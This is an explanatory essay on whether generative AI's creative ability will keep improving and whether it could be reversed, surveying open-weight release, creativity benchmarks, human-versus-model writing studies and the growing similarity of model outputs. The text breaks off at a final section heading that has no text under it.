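# Will generative AI keep improving, and can its creative ability be reversed?

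## What the claim says, and four things a reversal could mean

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, video or sound. It relies on generative models, which developers train on existing material so that they can produce new material of the same kind. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on such models, as do the image and video tools that followed it. Many people who use these tools believe that the models' creative ability will keep growing and that nobody can return it to the limits of a few years ago. Creative ability here means how good, original and varied a model's open-ended output is, as judged by tests or by people. Neither belief depends on whether a program can have anything of its own to express.

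### How developers make and store a generative model

Developers gather enormous amounts of text, pictures or recordings, largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter the rest. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and longest stage of training. The model is a network of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them. It receives a piece of data with a part missing, such as the next word of a sentence, and guesses the missing part. An algorithm compares the guess with the real thing and adjusts the connections slightly so that the next guess in a similar case is closer. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the report's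 example, a model trained this way on enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry can recognise an unfamiliar poem in that style and produce new verse like it.

The strengths of those connections are the model's weights, a long list of numbers that determines how the model turns any input into an output. Developers store the weights in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, while making a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate. Much of the argument about permanence depends on that difference in cost.

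Straight after pretraining, a model can imitate text well but is a poor assistant. Developers then shape its answers through post-training. They may train it further on a chosen collection of text, or have people rate its outputs and reward the ones people prefer. For mathematics and computer code, they can also reward answers that a program has checked. A short story has no correct answer to check against, so creative work has to be judged by human taste or another model's imitation of it.

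Running a finished model uses compute, the field's word for the amount of calculation a job takes, and more compute can produce a better answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system that replied at once answered with a sugar cube, while one that first wrote out several candidates and compared them found the right answer, a coffee bean. A model's ability therefore depends partly on its weights and partly on how much calculation its operator pays for, so an operator can make a tool worse by reducing its compute without changing the weights.

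Who holds the weights matters even more. A hosted model runs only on its developer's computers, and users send requests and get back results without ever seeing the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download and keep. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition that also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model handles), a full account of the model's design and enough code to run it on any input. Some developers instead give the weights only to approved researchers, or widen access in stages and watch what happens.

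The host of a model can monitor its use, cut off a customer, change the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Without the developer knowing, the new holder can retrain the copy for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats open-weight release as irrevocable for this reason.

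### The slogan and the remark

The claim is usually put as a slogan, that today's AI is the worst it will ever be. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies innovation and entrepreneurship, used a version of it on a podcast that Stanford Seed (2024), an institute at Stanford's business school, published on 11 June 2024. The last of his four rules for working with AI was "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." The host, Darius Teter, took this as a forecast and told listeners that the AI of the day would be nothing compared with what was coming. Mollick's own comment was more modest. He said that these were early days and that start-ups kept building products around the shortcomings of current models, which was an odd thing to bet on.

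That is advice about planning, and a planning rule can be worth following even if it sometimes turns out wrong. Out of context, it becomes a prediction. *Is OpenAI’s Sora Soaring AI Video to New Heights?*, a student's blog post from Western Washington University, ends with a video reviewer's version of the line, which is a flat statement about the future of AI-made video. Mollick was also more careful about creative work than the slogan suggests. He said that AI beats most people at coming up with business ideas, citing comparisons in which judges rated ideas by willingness to pay, but added that the very best ideas still came from people.

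Taken literally, the prediction is odd. Write F(t) for the frontier at time t, meaning the best performance that any existing model has reached, and A(t) for the best performance that some particular person can actually use. A can never exceed F. The slogan then amounts to

A(t) ≥ A(now), for every later t.

The slogan would hold even if progress stopped tomorrow, since the worst AI anyone would ever use would then also be the best. It fails for anyone whose tool disappears without an equal replacement, even if F keeps rising. People who repeat the slogan generally mean that F will rise, but they have committed themselves to the claim that A will never fall.

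"No way back" is a remark about people as much as about machines. In USC Annenberg's *AI and what it means for human creativity*, Dainius Krasauskas, then a master's student, describes a joke video he made to go with his CV. He asked ChatGPT for puns, cloned Barack Obama's voice with one tool and matched the lips to it with another, so that the former president appeared to praise his talent for innovation. He made it for free without leaving his room. He writes that after using generative AI, he knows there is no way back for him or anyone else, and concludes that it will stay whatever people do.

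His example supports the first half of this much better than the second. It shows why someone who has worked this way would not want to stop, but gives no reason to think the tools must remain available. ChatGPT, for one, is a service its owner can withdraw. Krasauskas says that people still sculpt by hand and practise calligraphy, so he plainly does not think a new method has to replace the old one.

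By 2026 the phrase was being applied more broadly. The National's *Viral Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI-generated fight scene* (2026) describes a widely read essay by Matt Shumer, an AI company's chief executive, and sums up its message as a "point of no return" for office work. It also discusses a clip of the two actors fighting on a roof, which a film-maker said he made from a two-line prompt. The columnist grants that AI video went from a laughing stock to near-perfect imitation in a few years, but he doubts it will ever be genuinely creative because he thinks a model can copy a style without having a point of view.

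### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Rebuilt, it needs four premises:

1. Ability keeps rising. Each generation of models beats the last, because developers keep adding data, compute and better methods.
2. What is built gets copied. Weights spread as files, and developers can train new models on the outputs of stronger ones.
3. The know-how is public. Enough people understand how to make a model that losing any particular one would only mean a delay.
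4. Competition defeats restraint. Whoever stops hands the advantage to a rival, so nobody stops for long.

Rising ability is a premise about growth. The other three premises are about permanence, and they would play the same role in the argument even if models never improved again. Mollick made a similar point in July 2023 in "On holding back the strange AI tide", an essay in his newsletter *One Useful Thing*. He argued that the AI then available would bring a great deal of change even if it never got any better, though he thought it highly unlikely that progress would stop.

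Copying shows the separation most clearly. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who obtained highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread existing abilities even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights private.

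Either half of the claim can be false while the other is true. If training runs become too expensive and the newest models stop improving, growth ends, but the files that people have already downloaded work exactly as before. If one company's hosted models improve every year but nobody copies them, and the company then goes bankrupt and its successor wipes the disks, the ability is lost despite the growth. A record of improvement is evidence of what developers have achieved so far, but very weak evidence of what would survive if they stopped.

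Competition fits less neatly than the other three, because a race between companies also pushes ability upwards and so partly supports the claim that growth will continue. But it addresses only one way growth could end, which is people deciding to end it. Growth could still end for lack of data, however hard companies compete.

The premises are also not equally secure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones within a few months, which supports the premise about copying. The premise that the know-how is public looks weaker. The general method is in textbooks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers make most of the advanced models. Public knowledge may be enough to build a decent model but not the best one. The novelist Vernor Vinge gave the classic statement of the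 premise about competition in 1993, arguing that a ban on such technology only ensures that someone else develops it first.

### Four senses of reversal

"Reversal" covers at least four different events, and people who argue about it are often picturing different ones.

The frontier falls when no existing model can do what the best one once did. In the same way, a village choir that loses its only soprano who can reach the top notes can still sing, but no longer has anyone who can sing certain pieces.

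In a loss of access, the ability still exists, but the people who relied on it can no longer use it. The makers of *Critterz*, an early feature film produced mostly with AI, were using OpenAI's video generator Sora and had to rebuild after OpenAI shut it down, as the director explained in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI killed the tool behind this AI film*.

Losing the means to rebuild a model is harder to notice, because existing models may run as well as ever after the skills, data or chips needed to make another like them are gone.

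Disuse means that people could use the ability but choose or agree not to. Student journalists at Goldsmiths report that the Academy said in May 2026 that only human performances and human-authored screenplays are eligible for Oscars. The film-maker Guillermo del Toro has said he hopes to stay uninterested in generative AI until he dies.

Each premise, if true, closes off some of these and leaves others open.

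| Sense of reversal | Premise that would rule it out | What stays open even then |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of the frontier | Copying; also rising ability, for as long as the rise lasts | The best model may be a hosted one that nobody has copied |
| Loss of access | Copying, for people who hold a copy and can run it | Users of hosted models, and anyone without the computers |
| Loss of the means to rebuild | Public know-how | Data, chips and unpublished methods |
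| Disuse | Competition | People and institutions with no rival to fear |

The strong claim, that there is no way back, therefore holds only if copying, public know-how and competition are all strong enough to close the gaps in the right-hand column. A weaker claim, that someone will still have some decent generative models, requires only a few surviving copies and machines to run them on.

These reversals can also happen together, and the combinations matter more than the single events. If frontier capability falls but the means to rebuild it survive, the world loses some years and a good deal of money. If the means to rebuild disappear too, the loss could last for generations. Loss of access tends to be temporary where rivals offer something similar, and the *Critterz* team did rebuild.

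Competition can keep people using AI, but it can also favour restraint where audiences or prize-givers value human work as such. Mollick reported in 2023 that when employers ban AI, staff secretly keep using it on their phones, which is a small-scale example of competition sustaining use. The Academy's rule, by contrast, rewards people who abstain.

### Three positions

The first position is that growth will continue and nobody can undo it. The economist Noah Smith comes close to this view on his blog Noahpinion. He accepts that fear might lead the world to slow AI down, but he does not believe the world could stop it completely.

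In the second meaning, growth slows or stops, but what already exists remains. This view combines a possible plateau, one of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s scenarios for 2030, with the report's finding that nobody can recall open-weight models.

The third meaning is that reversal is possible if people choose it. In *An AI takeover is not inevitable* (Los Angeles Times, April 2023), Rebecca Ackermann argued that machines will take over creative work only if society keeps undervaluing the people who do it. A bolder version draws on the argument that even nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

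## How much the creative ability of models has grown

Findings conflict on whether models have become better at creative work, although rising ability looks like the easiest of the four premises to check. Anyone can give old and new models the same test and compare the scores, but over roughly the same two years, one team found no gain and another found steady gains. Trained and ordinary readers also disagree about whether AI prose is better than human prose.

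### Two tests that psychologists wrote for people

Most studies of creativity in large language models, which generate text, use tests from psychology. The two most common tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas in response to an open question.

In the Alternative Uses Task, people have a limited time to list uses for an everyday object other than its normal one. Scorers can count the answers (fluency), count the kinds of use among them (flexibility), rate how unusual each one is (originality) and sometimes give credit for detail (elaboration). If someone suggests using a brick as a doorstop, a paperweight, and red powder for face paint, fluency is 3 and flexibility is 2, because the doorstop and the paperweight both rely on the brick's weight. If a rater gives these ideas 1.4, 1.6 and 3.9 out of 5 for originality, the average is 2.3, and the face paint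 accounts for most of it. The version for models is often shorter. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), the model gives five uses for a belt or a brick, and another language model scores them.

The Divergent Association Task, which Olson and colleagues published in 2021, asks for ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible in all their meanings and uses. A program does the marking. It looks up each word in an embedding, a table that turns words into lists of numbers so that words people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. It then compares every pair of words:

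score = 100 × the average, over all pairs, of (1 − the cosine of the angle between the two words' lists)

In a made-up example with three words, the distances are 0.20 between cat and dog, 0.90 between cat and treaty, and 0.88 between dog and treaty. They average 0.66, so the score is 66. If gravel replaces dog, the distances might be 0.84, 0.90 and 0.93, which gives a score of 89. The score doesn't measure whether anyone finds the words interesting, so picking nouns at random from a dictionary would be a good strategy.

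*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports that people's scores on the word test correlate with their scores on the Alternative Uses Task and stay stable when they retake the word test. The link between divergent thinking and creativity more broadly is modest. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta cite a meta-analysis that puts the correlation at 0.27, which means that divergent thinking accounts for about 7% of the differences between people on other measures of creativity.

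### Fourteen models and no clear gain

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave both tests to 14 widely used models in late February and early March 2025. Each model took the word test 100 times under each of two prompts, starting fresh every time. For the uses test, they asked for 100 uses at a time, and the program OpenScoring rated the originality of the answers. They converted the scores to percentiles using results from 8,907 people for the word test and 151 for the uses test. A model at the 50th percentile does as well as the average person.

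| Model | Word test, mean percentile | Uses test, mean percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 82.3 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.7 (Anthropic) | 82.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 74.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 35.7 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B (DeepSeek) | 22.9 | 71.5 |

All 14 models beat the average person at finding uses for objects, but seven did worse than the average person at choosing unrelated words. GPT-4o and o3-mini were the two best models on the first test and among the three worst on the second, which suggests that the two tests don't measure a single creative ability.

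Haase and colleagues compared their results with figures that other researchers had published in 2023. On the word test, GPT-4 reached the 82.5th percentile in 2023, far above GPT-4o's 43rd in 2025. On the uses test, GPT-4's originality averaged 3.22 for five objects in March 2023. The 2025 figure was 3.67, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Haase and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that creative performance had increased over the previous 18 to 24 months.

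This does not rule out an increase. The originality score rose, and five objects are too few to detect anything but a large change. The large drop on the word test was for GPT-4o, but the frontier depends on the best model. Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 scored about 82, the same as GPT-4 two years earlier, so the best score on this test did not improve. Comparisons between studies are also unreliable because the prompt affects scores so much. Claude 3.5 rose from the 49th percentile to the 78th when the prompt named the test.

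In the most quoted result, only 3 of 1,061 model responses on the uses test (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human responses. One in ten human responses gets there by definition, so Haase and colleagues estimate that people are about 36 times more likely to produce something that good. This probably understates what models can do, because a "response" seems to have been a whole list of uses for one object. Each model has exactly 56 or 112 scores in this part of the experiment, both multiples of 14, the number of objects in the paper's list. A list with one brilliant idea and dozens of dull ones would get a middling score. The result therefore suggests that models rarely sustain top-tenth originality over a whole list, but it doesn't show how often they produce a single idea that good.

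Answers from the same model to the same prompt also varied widely in quality. GPT-4.5 averaged the 75th percentile on the word test but fell below the average person in 6 of its 100 attempts. Only Llama 3.3 scored above the average person every time. On the uses test, each model's best response was about 25 percentile points above its worst. A researcher who tests a model once could easily misjudge it, and someone using a chatbot for ideas will often do better by asking again.

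In the version published in the *Journal of Creativity* in November 2025, Haase and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to stop models from making things up may have caused the stagnation by also reducing the loose association that the word test depends on. They did not test this idea.

### A broader measure that does rise

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a more encouraging result. It tested 17 models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on eight tasks from three domains. The divergent thinking tasks included both of the tests above. For creative writing, models wrote stories from a plot or from a few required words. For logical reasoning, they had to find unusual solutions to mathematics problems or write programs without common tools such as "while" loops. Hou and colleagues sorted the measures into quality, novelty and diversity, scaled each from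 0 to 1, and averaged them. When they plotted the scores against the models' release dates, the fitted line rose for all three.

They measured something broader than Haase and colleagues did. Quality includes whether a program runs and a mathematical answer is correct, so a model that gets better at coding also gets a higher creativity score. The separate scores for each domain show where the difference comes from.

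| Model | Divergent thinking | Creative writing | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (small, open-weight) | 0.679 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.765 | 0.507 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 | 0.518 | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.768 | 0.571 | 0.726 |

The biggest models were about 15% ahead of the smaller open ones in writing and reasoning but had no significant lead in divergent thinking. The two teams therefore largely agree where their work overlaps. Hou and colleagues suggest that developers train models heavily on code, mathematics and some kinds of writing, and that none has particularly emphasized divergent thinking.

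The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this upward trend. Some of their novelty measures reward text or solutions that differ from existing ones, and newer models have seen more existing work, which may give them an advantage unrelated to originality. The novelty measures also agree poorly with one another. The models that wrote the most surprising stories tended, if anything, to find less unusual solutions to coding problems (a correlation of −0.25). A rise in the average of such measures therefore doesn't mean that any particular kind of originality has improved.

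### Stories by people and stories by models

Tests with fixed scoring don't measure whether anyone wants to read the result. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) compares short stories of at most five sentences by 60 people and 60 models. Each story had to include three given words, such as stamp, letter and send, and avoid the obvious plot. After outliers were removed, 431 stories remained, which three groups of judges rated from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. The lay judges were 96 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and they rated 273 of the stories. The third group was three AI models.

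| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of AI stories | Correct guesses of who wrote the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| AI models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts and lay readers reached opposite verdicts by margins of more than a point. Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for what predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher marks to stories that differed from the others in content. Lay readers and AI judges gave higher marks to stories with more distinct words and lower marks to those that differed most in content. The AI stories were longer and had more complicated sentences, which may have passed for creativity. They were also more repetitive, with the phrase "in the heart of the" appearing 33 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

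Two details weaken the case for human superiority. The 60 models included many small ones, some with only about a billion adjustable weights, so the AI average is a poor guide to how well the best models write. The judges were not told who wrote each story, but the experts could nearly always tell, so a judge who dislikes the style of AI writing could still mark it down.

### Imitating fifty authors

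Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, dealt with that problem by changing the model's style. They asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage, then wrote their own version in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. Readers then saw a human and an AI version side by side, unlabelled, and chose the better one. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees.

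In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow collection of material. They bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors and cut them into passages. GPT-4o summarized each passage, and they trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the original prose. They left out the passages that the writers had imitated, so that the models could not simply reproduce them from memory.

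The results are odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI version, a ratio below 1 means they favoured the human one, and a ratio of 1 means no preference.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: better writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers: better writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

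With ordinary prompting, the experts strongly preferred human writing, but general readers already thought the AI wrote better. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. The experts preferred its prose only mildly (their estimated chance of choosing it was 58%), but they did so for most of the authors. When Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled all the readers, the AI version won more often than not on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Much of what the experts disliked seems to have been a recognisable, clichéd house style, which fine-tuning removed.

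GPT-4o was used in both rounds, so a newer generation of model did not cause the reversal. Fine-tuning it and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the AI's raw text would still need a lot of editing. Tests of ordinary chatbots can therefore badly underestimate what the same models can do after fine-tuning.

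The experiment measures a narrow skill, however. Both the model and the human writers worked from a summary of the events and wrote in somebody else's voice, so neither had to come up with something to say. General readers also agreed very little about which passage was better, scoring around 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment with 131 lay judges. It uses the same 28 writers and 50 authors, so it is not an independent replication. It reports that, by majority vote, experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, and the AI version in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The paper mainly adds interviews with 21 of the writers, who had just learned that they had often preferred the AI version. Many said they could no longer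 confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their own expertise.

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* as independent support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. The sample is large, but these were newspaper readers who chose to take the quiz, so they are not a random group. The 54% result is also close to an even split.

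### Pictures, video and music

For pictures, video and music, the usual yardstick is a preference ranking. A website shows a visitor two outputs made from the same prompt by unnamed models and asks which is better. After many votes, each model gets a rating, typically by a method that chess players use to rank one another. If the models' ratings are R₁ and R₂, the formula predicts that voters will choose the first with probability

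P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 300 points above is expected to win about 85%. Only the differences matter, since adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change these predictions. Ratings can therefore measure growth only if old models stay in the pool, so that voters can compare a clip made by a 2026 model with one made by a 2023 model.

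Even then, the ranking measures preference, and voters may choose a picture because it follows the prompt more closely or has better lighting. Such rankings usually compare models only with other models, so they can show that a new image generator beats an old one, but not how either compares with an illustrator. The voters are mostly ordinary visitors, and ordinary readers rewarded elaborate language over new ideas in short stories. Something similar may happen with pictures. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite work by Porquet and colleagues on how illustrators can regard AI imitations of their styles as failures while other people are ready to use them in place of the illustrators' work.

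Another kind of test measures whether people can tell AI work from human work. Haase and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which AI pictures fooled experts. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhou and Lee of artists who had adopted generative tools. These artists reported producing 50% more work, and audiences engaged with it more, but the work also grew more alike over time. Output and popularity can both rise without the pictures becoming more original.

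### Why the scores can mislead

Creativity tests designed for people are hard for reasons that barely apply to models. A person listing uses for a brick has to hold several ideas in mind and has limited time. *CREATE* (2026) notes that models can take in long texts and generate many answers in parallel, so the same task is comparatively easy for them. It instead asks models for new connections between real people and things, such as the racing driver Sebastian Vettel, where a stock answer is less likely to exist.

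Models may also have seen answers to the tests in their training data. The Alternative Uses Task has been in print for more than sixty years, and many sample responses are online. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) cites a case in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave answers copied directly from psychology journals and test manuals. Haase and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the task explains why their models did so well and so evenly on it. If so, part of the models' lead over the average person comes from training on published material about the test.

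A high score may also not carry over to creative work. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that nobody has established that tests like the word task predict how creative a model will be on real tasks, and it describes the evidence for people as limited too. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* stresses that creative work also has to suit its purpose. The word task doesn't test this, since it only requires ten unrelated nouns.

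Many researchers use an AI model to rate stories because it is quick and cheap. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested this practice with 100 human stories from an online collection and 100 stories by five models. People and an AI judge rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing where they came from. People saw little difference. They rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. For creativity, the AI stories averaged 3.27 and the human stories 3.16, which was not a significant difference. The AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every one of them 5 out of 5 for creativity.

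Such a judge cannot measure growth, because it has already given every AI story the maximum score and a better model could not score higher. On the human stories, its ratings correlated weakly with people's for creativity (0.23) and almost not at all for surprise (0.01). The Creativity Index, a formula that measures how much of a text overlaps with existing writing and which Hou and colleagues include among their eight tasks, correlated even more weakly with human ratings of creativity (0.07).

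Some automatic marks are still useful. Hou and colleagues checked their AI judges against people, task by task, and kept only the measures on which the judge agreed with the other raters about as well as a human rater did. However, their human raters were mostly computer scientists and had few examples to mark. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 160 story assignments, either in one message or a piece at a time over five to nine messages. Three people and a set of AI graders both found that the piecemeal stories held together less well. The AI graders rated the piecemeal stories slightly more original, while the people rated them less original, by a margin too small to be sure of. AI graders may be reasonable judges of whether a story makes sense, but their marks for originality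 deserve less trust.

### What has improved and what remains unmeasured

Models have improved most clearly in competence. Newer models write more coherently and handle awkward constraints in code and mathematics much better than older ones. Evidence that their prose has improved comes from human readers as well as AI graders. In blind comparisons, general readers now choose AI passages at least as often as human ones.

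The evidence for growth is weakest for originality. On the word test, the best models of early 2025 scored about the same as GPT-4 did in 2023, and in Hou and colleagues' tasks a small open-weight model came close to the biggest ones in divergent thinking. Fine-tuned models can beat trained writers at imitating a known author, but this doesn't show that they can produce a voice of their own that readers would want to imitate.

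The models tested are also well behind the current frontier. The newest ones in the studies by Haase, Hou, Ismayilzada and Chakrabarty came out in the first half of 2025 or earlier. Coding and reasoning scores have risen a great deal since then, but we can't use those scores to judge creative ability if Hou and colleagues are right that strength in one domain rarely carries over to another.

Long works are another gap, because the story and imitation experiments used passages of no more than a few hundred words, too short to test plot or character development. Chakrabarty and colleagues also leave open whether readers would still prefer AI prose if they knew where it came from. The most useful experiment these teams have not run would be to give every generation of models since 2023 the same creative assignments, mix in human work, and have the same panel of expert and ordinary readers judge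 everything without labels.

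## Why newer models produce more similar work

A model's individual answers can improve while its work as a whole becomes less varied. Suppose a hundred people each ask a chatbot for the plot of a ghost story. An old model gives them a hundred different clumsy plots, and a new one gives ninety of them the same good plot. Anyone who reads one plot will notice an improvement, and a test that marks answers one at a time will show one too. Higher quality can easily hide this growing similarity, or homogenisation, which is a decline in creative ability because variety is part of that ability.

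### Three years of models compared

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested whether different developers' models are growing more alike. They collected 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model took the Alternative Uses Task with ten objects and answered 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into chatbots.

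They then turned each whole answer into an embedding, as the word test does with single words, and measured the cosine distance between answers. It is 0 when two texts point the same way in meaning and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. Patel and colleagues sorted the release dates into nine successive periods. Within each period they compared only models from different developers, since two models from one company may share data and design. They averaged the distances over all the prompts and fitted a straight line:

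distance = a + s × period, with periods numbered 1 to 9

A negative slope s means models are converging. To keep developers with many models from dominating the fit, they refitted the line 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each developer in each period.

On the uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the everyday requests, the distance fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The slope was negative in all 1,000 repeats for both sets of prompts.

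The first fall is large, and it comes from a test in which models are told to be as original as possible. The second is only about 5%, most of it since 2025. Patel and colleagues point out that they took only one answer per model per prompt, which shows little of the range of answers each model could give. They also relied on one embedding program and did not control for the length of answers. The earliest periods contain few models, so a handful of comparisons from 2023 disproportionately affect the line.

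### Alike in gist, different in detail

An embedding represents a whole text as a single point, so it can miss differences that a reader would see. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated only moderately with people's ratings of meaning (0.42). A method that matched the two texts sentence by sentence did better (0.61). Embedding similarity was almost unrelated to people's ratings of form, such as length and layout.

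Qiu and colleagues then applied 25 measures to 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which agrees with Patel and colleagues. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, and models also differed more in vocabulary richness and in how they ended their answers. Of the 21 measures of difference between models that changed significantly, 14 rose.

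Within a single model, the trend was the opposite. Across many answers to the same prompt, 17 of the 22 significant changes were towards greater similarity. Asking one new model the same question ten times therefore gives less variety than before, while asking ten different models gives answers with a more similar gist but different details. The models tested were mostly small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

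### Models against people

Similarity counts as a loss only if people would have done better. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to models from seven companies: the uses test, the unrelated-words test, and forward flow, in which the respondent starts from a word such as "snow" and keeps writing down the next word that comes to mind. They scored how original each respondent was, then measured how much the respondents' answers differed from one another.

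| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, models and people were about equally original, but people differed from one another much more than models did on every test. Part of the gap on the uses test came from phrasing, because it roughly halved when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people). Wenger also co-authored the study by Patel and colleagues, and both studies used the same embedding program. Their prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the results suggest that models started well below the human level of variety and have since moved further from it.

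The 100 everyday requests come from Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended queries that Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models answer each of the 100 requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

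In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute how much the similarity scores prove. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Those answers mostly respond to different requests, so they naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. This doesn't explain all of it, because the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

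They also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Only a matched set of human answers could settle that. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett's comparison with humans is therefore stronger evidence that models fall short, although it covers only short, artificial tasks.

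### When people write with AI

The narrowing can pass from models to the people who use them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

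When writers could see up to five AI-generated ideas, their stories' ratings rose by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was). Writers with low scores on the unrelated-words test gained most, and those with high scores gained little. The aided stories were also modestly more similar to one another, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the tool but readers as a group get a narrower choice.

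A more recent experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied how much of the creative work people handed to AI. The more the AI did, the more the stories drew on fantasy, crime and science fiction, and the less on the writers' own experience. Each story also mixed more genres, an average of about 4.1 where the AI did the most and 3.5 where people wrote without it, so a reader of any one story might well have found it richer.

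### How rewards narrow a model's output

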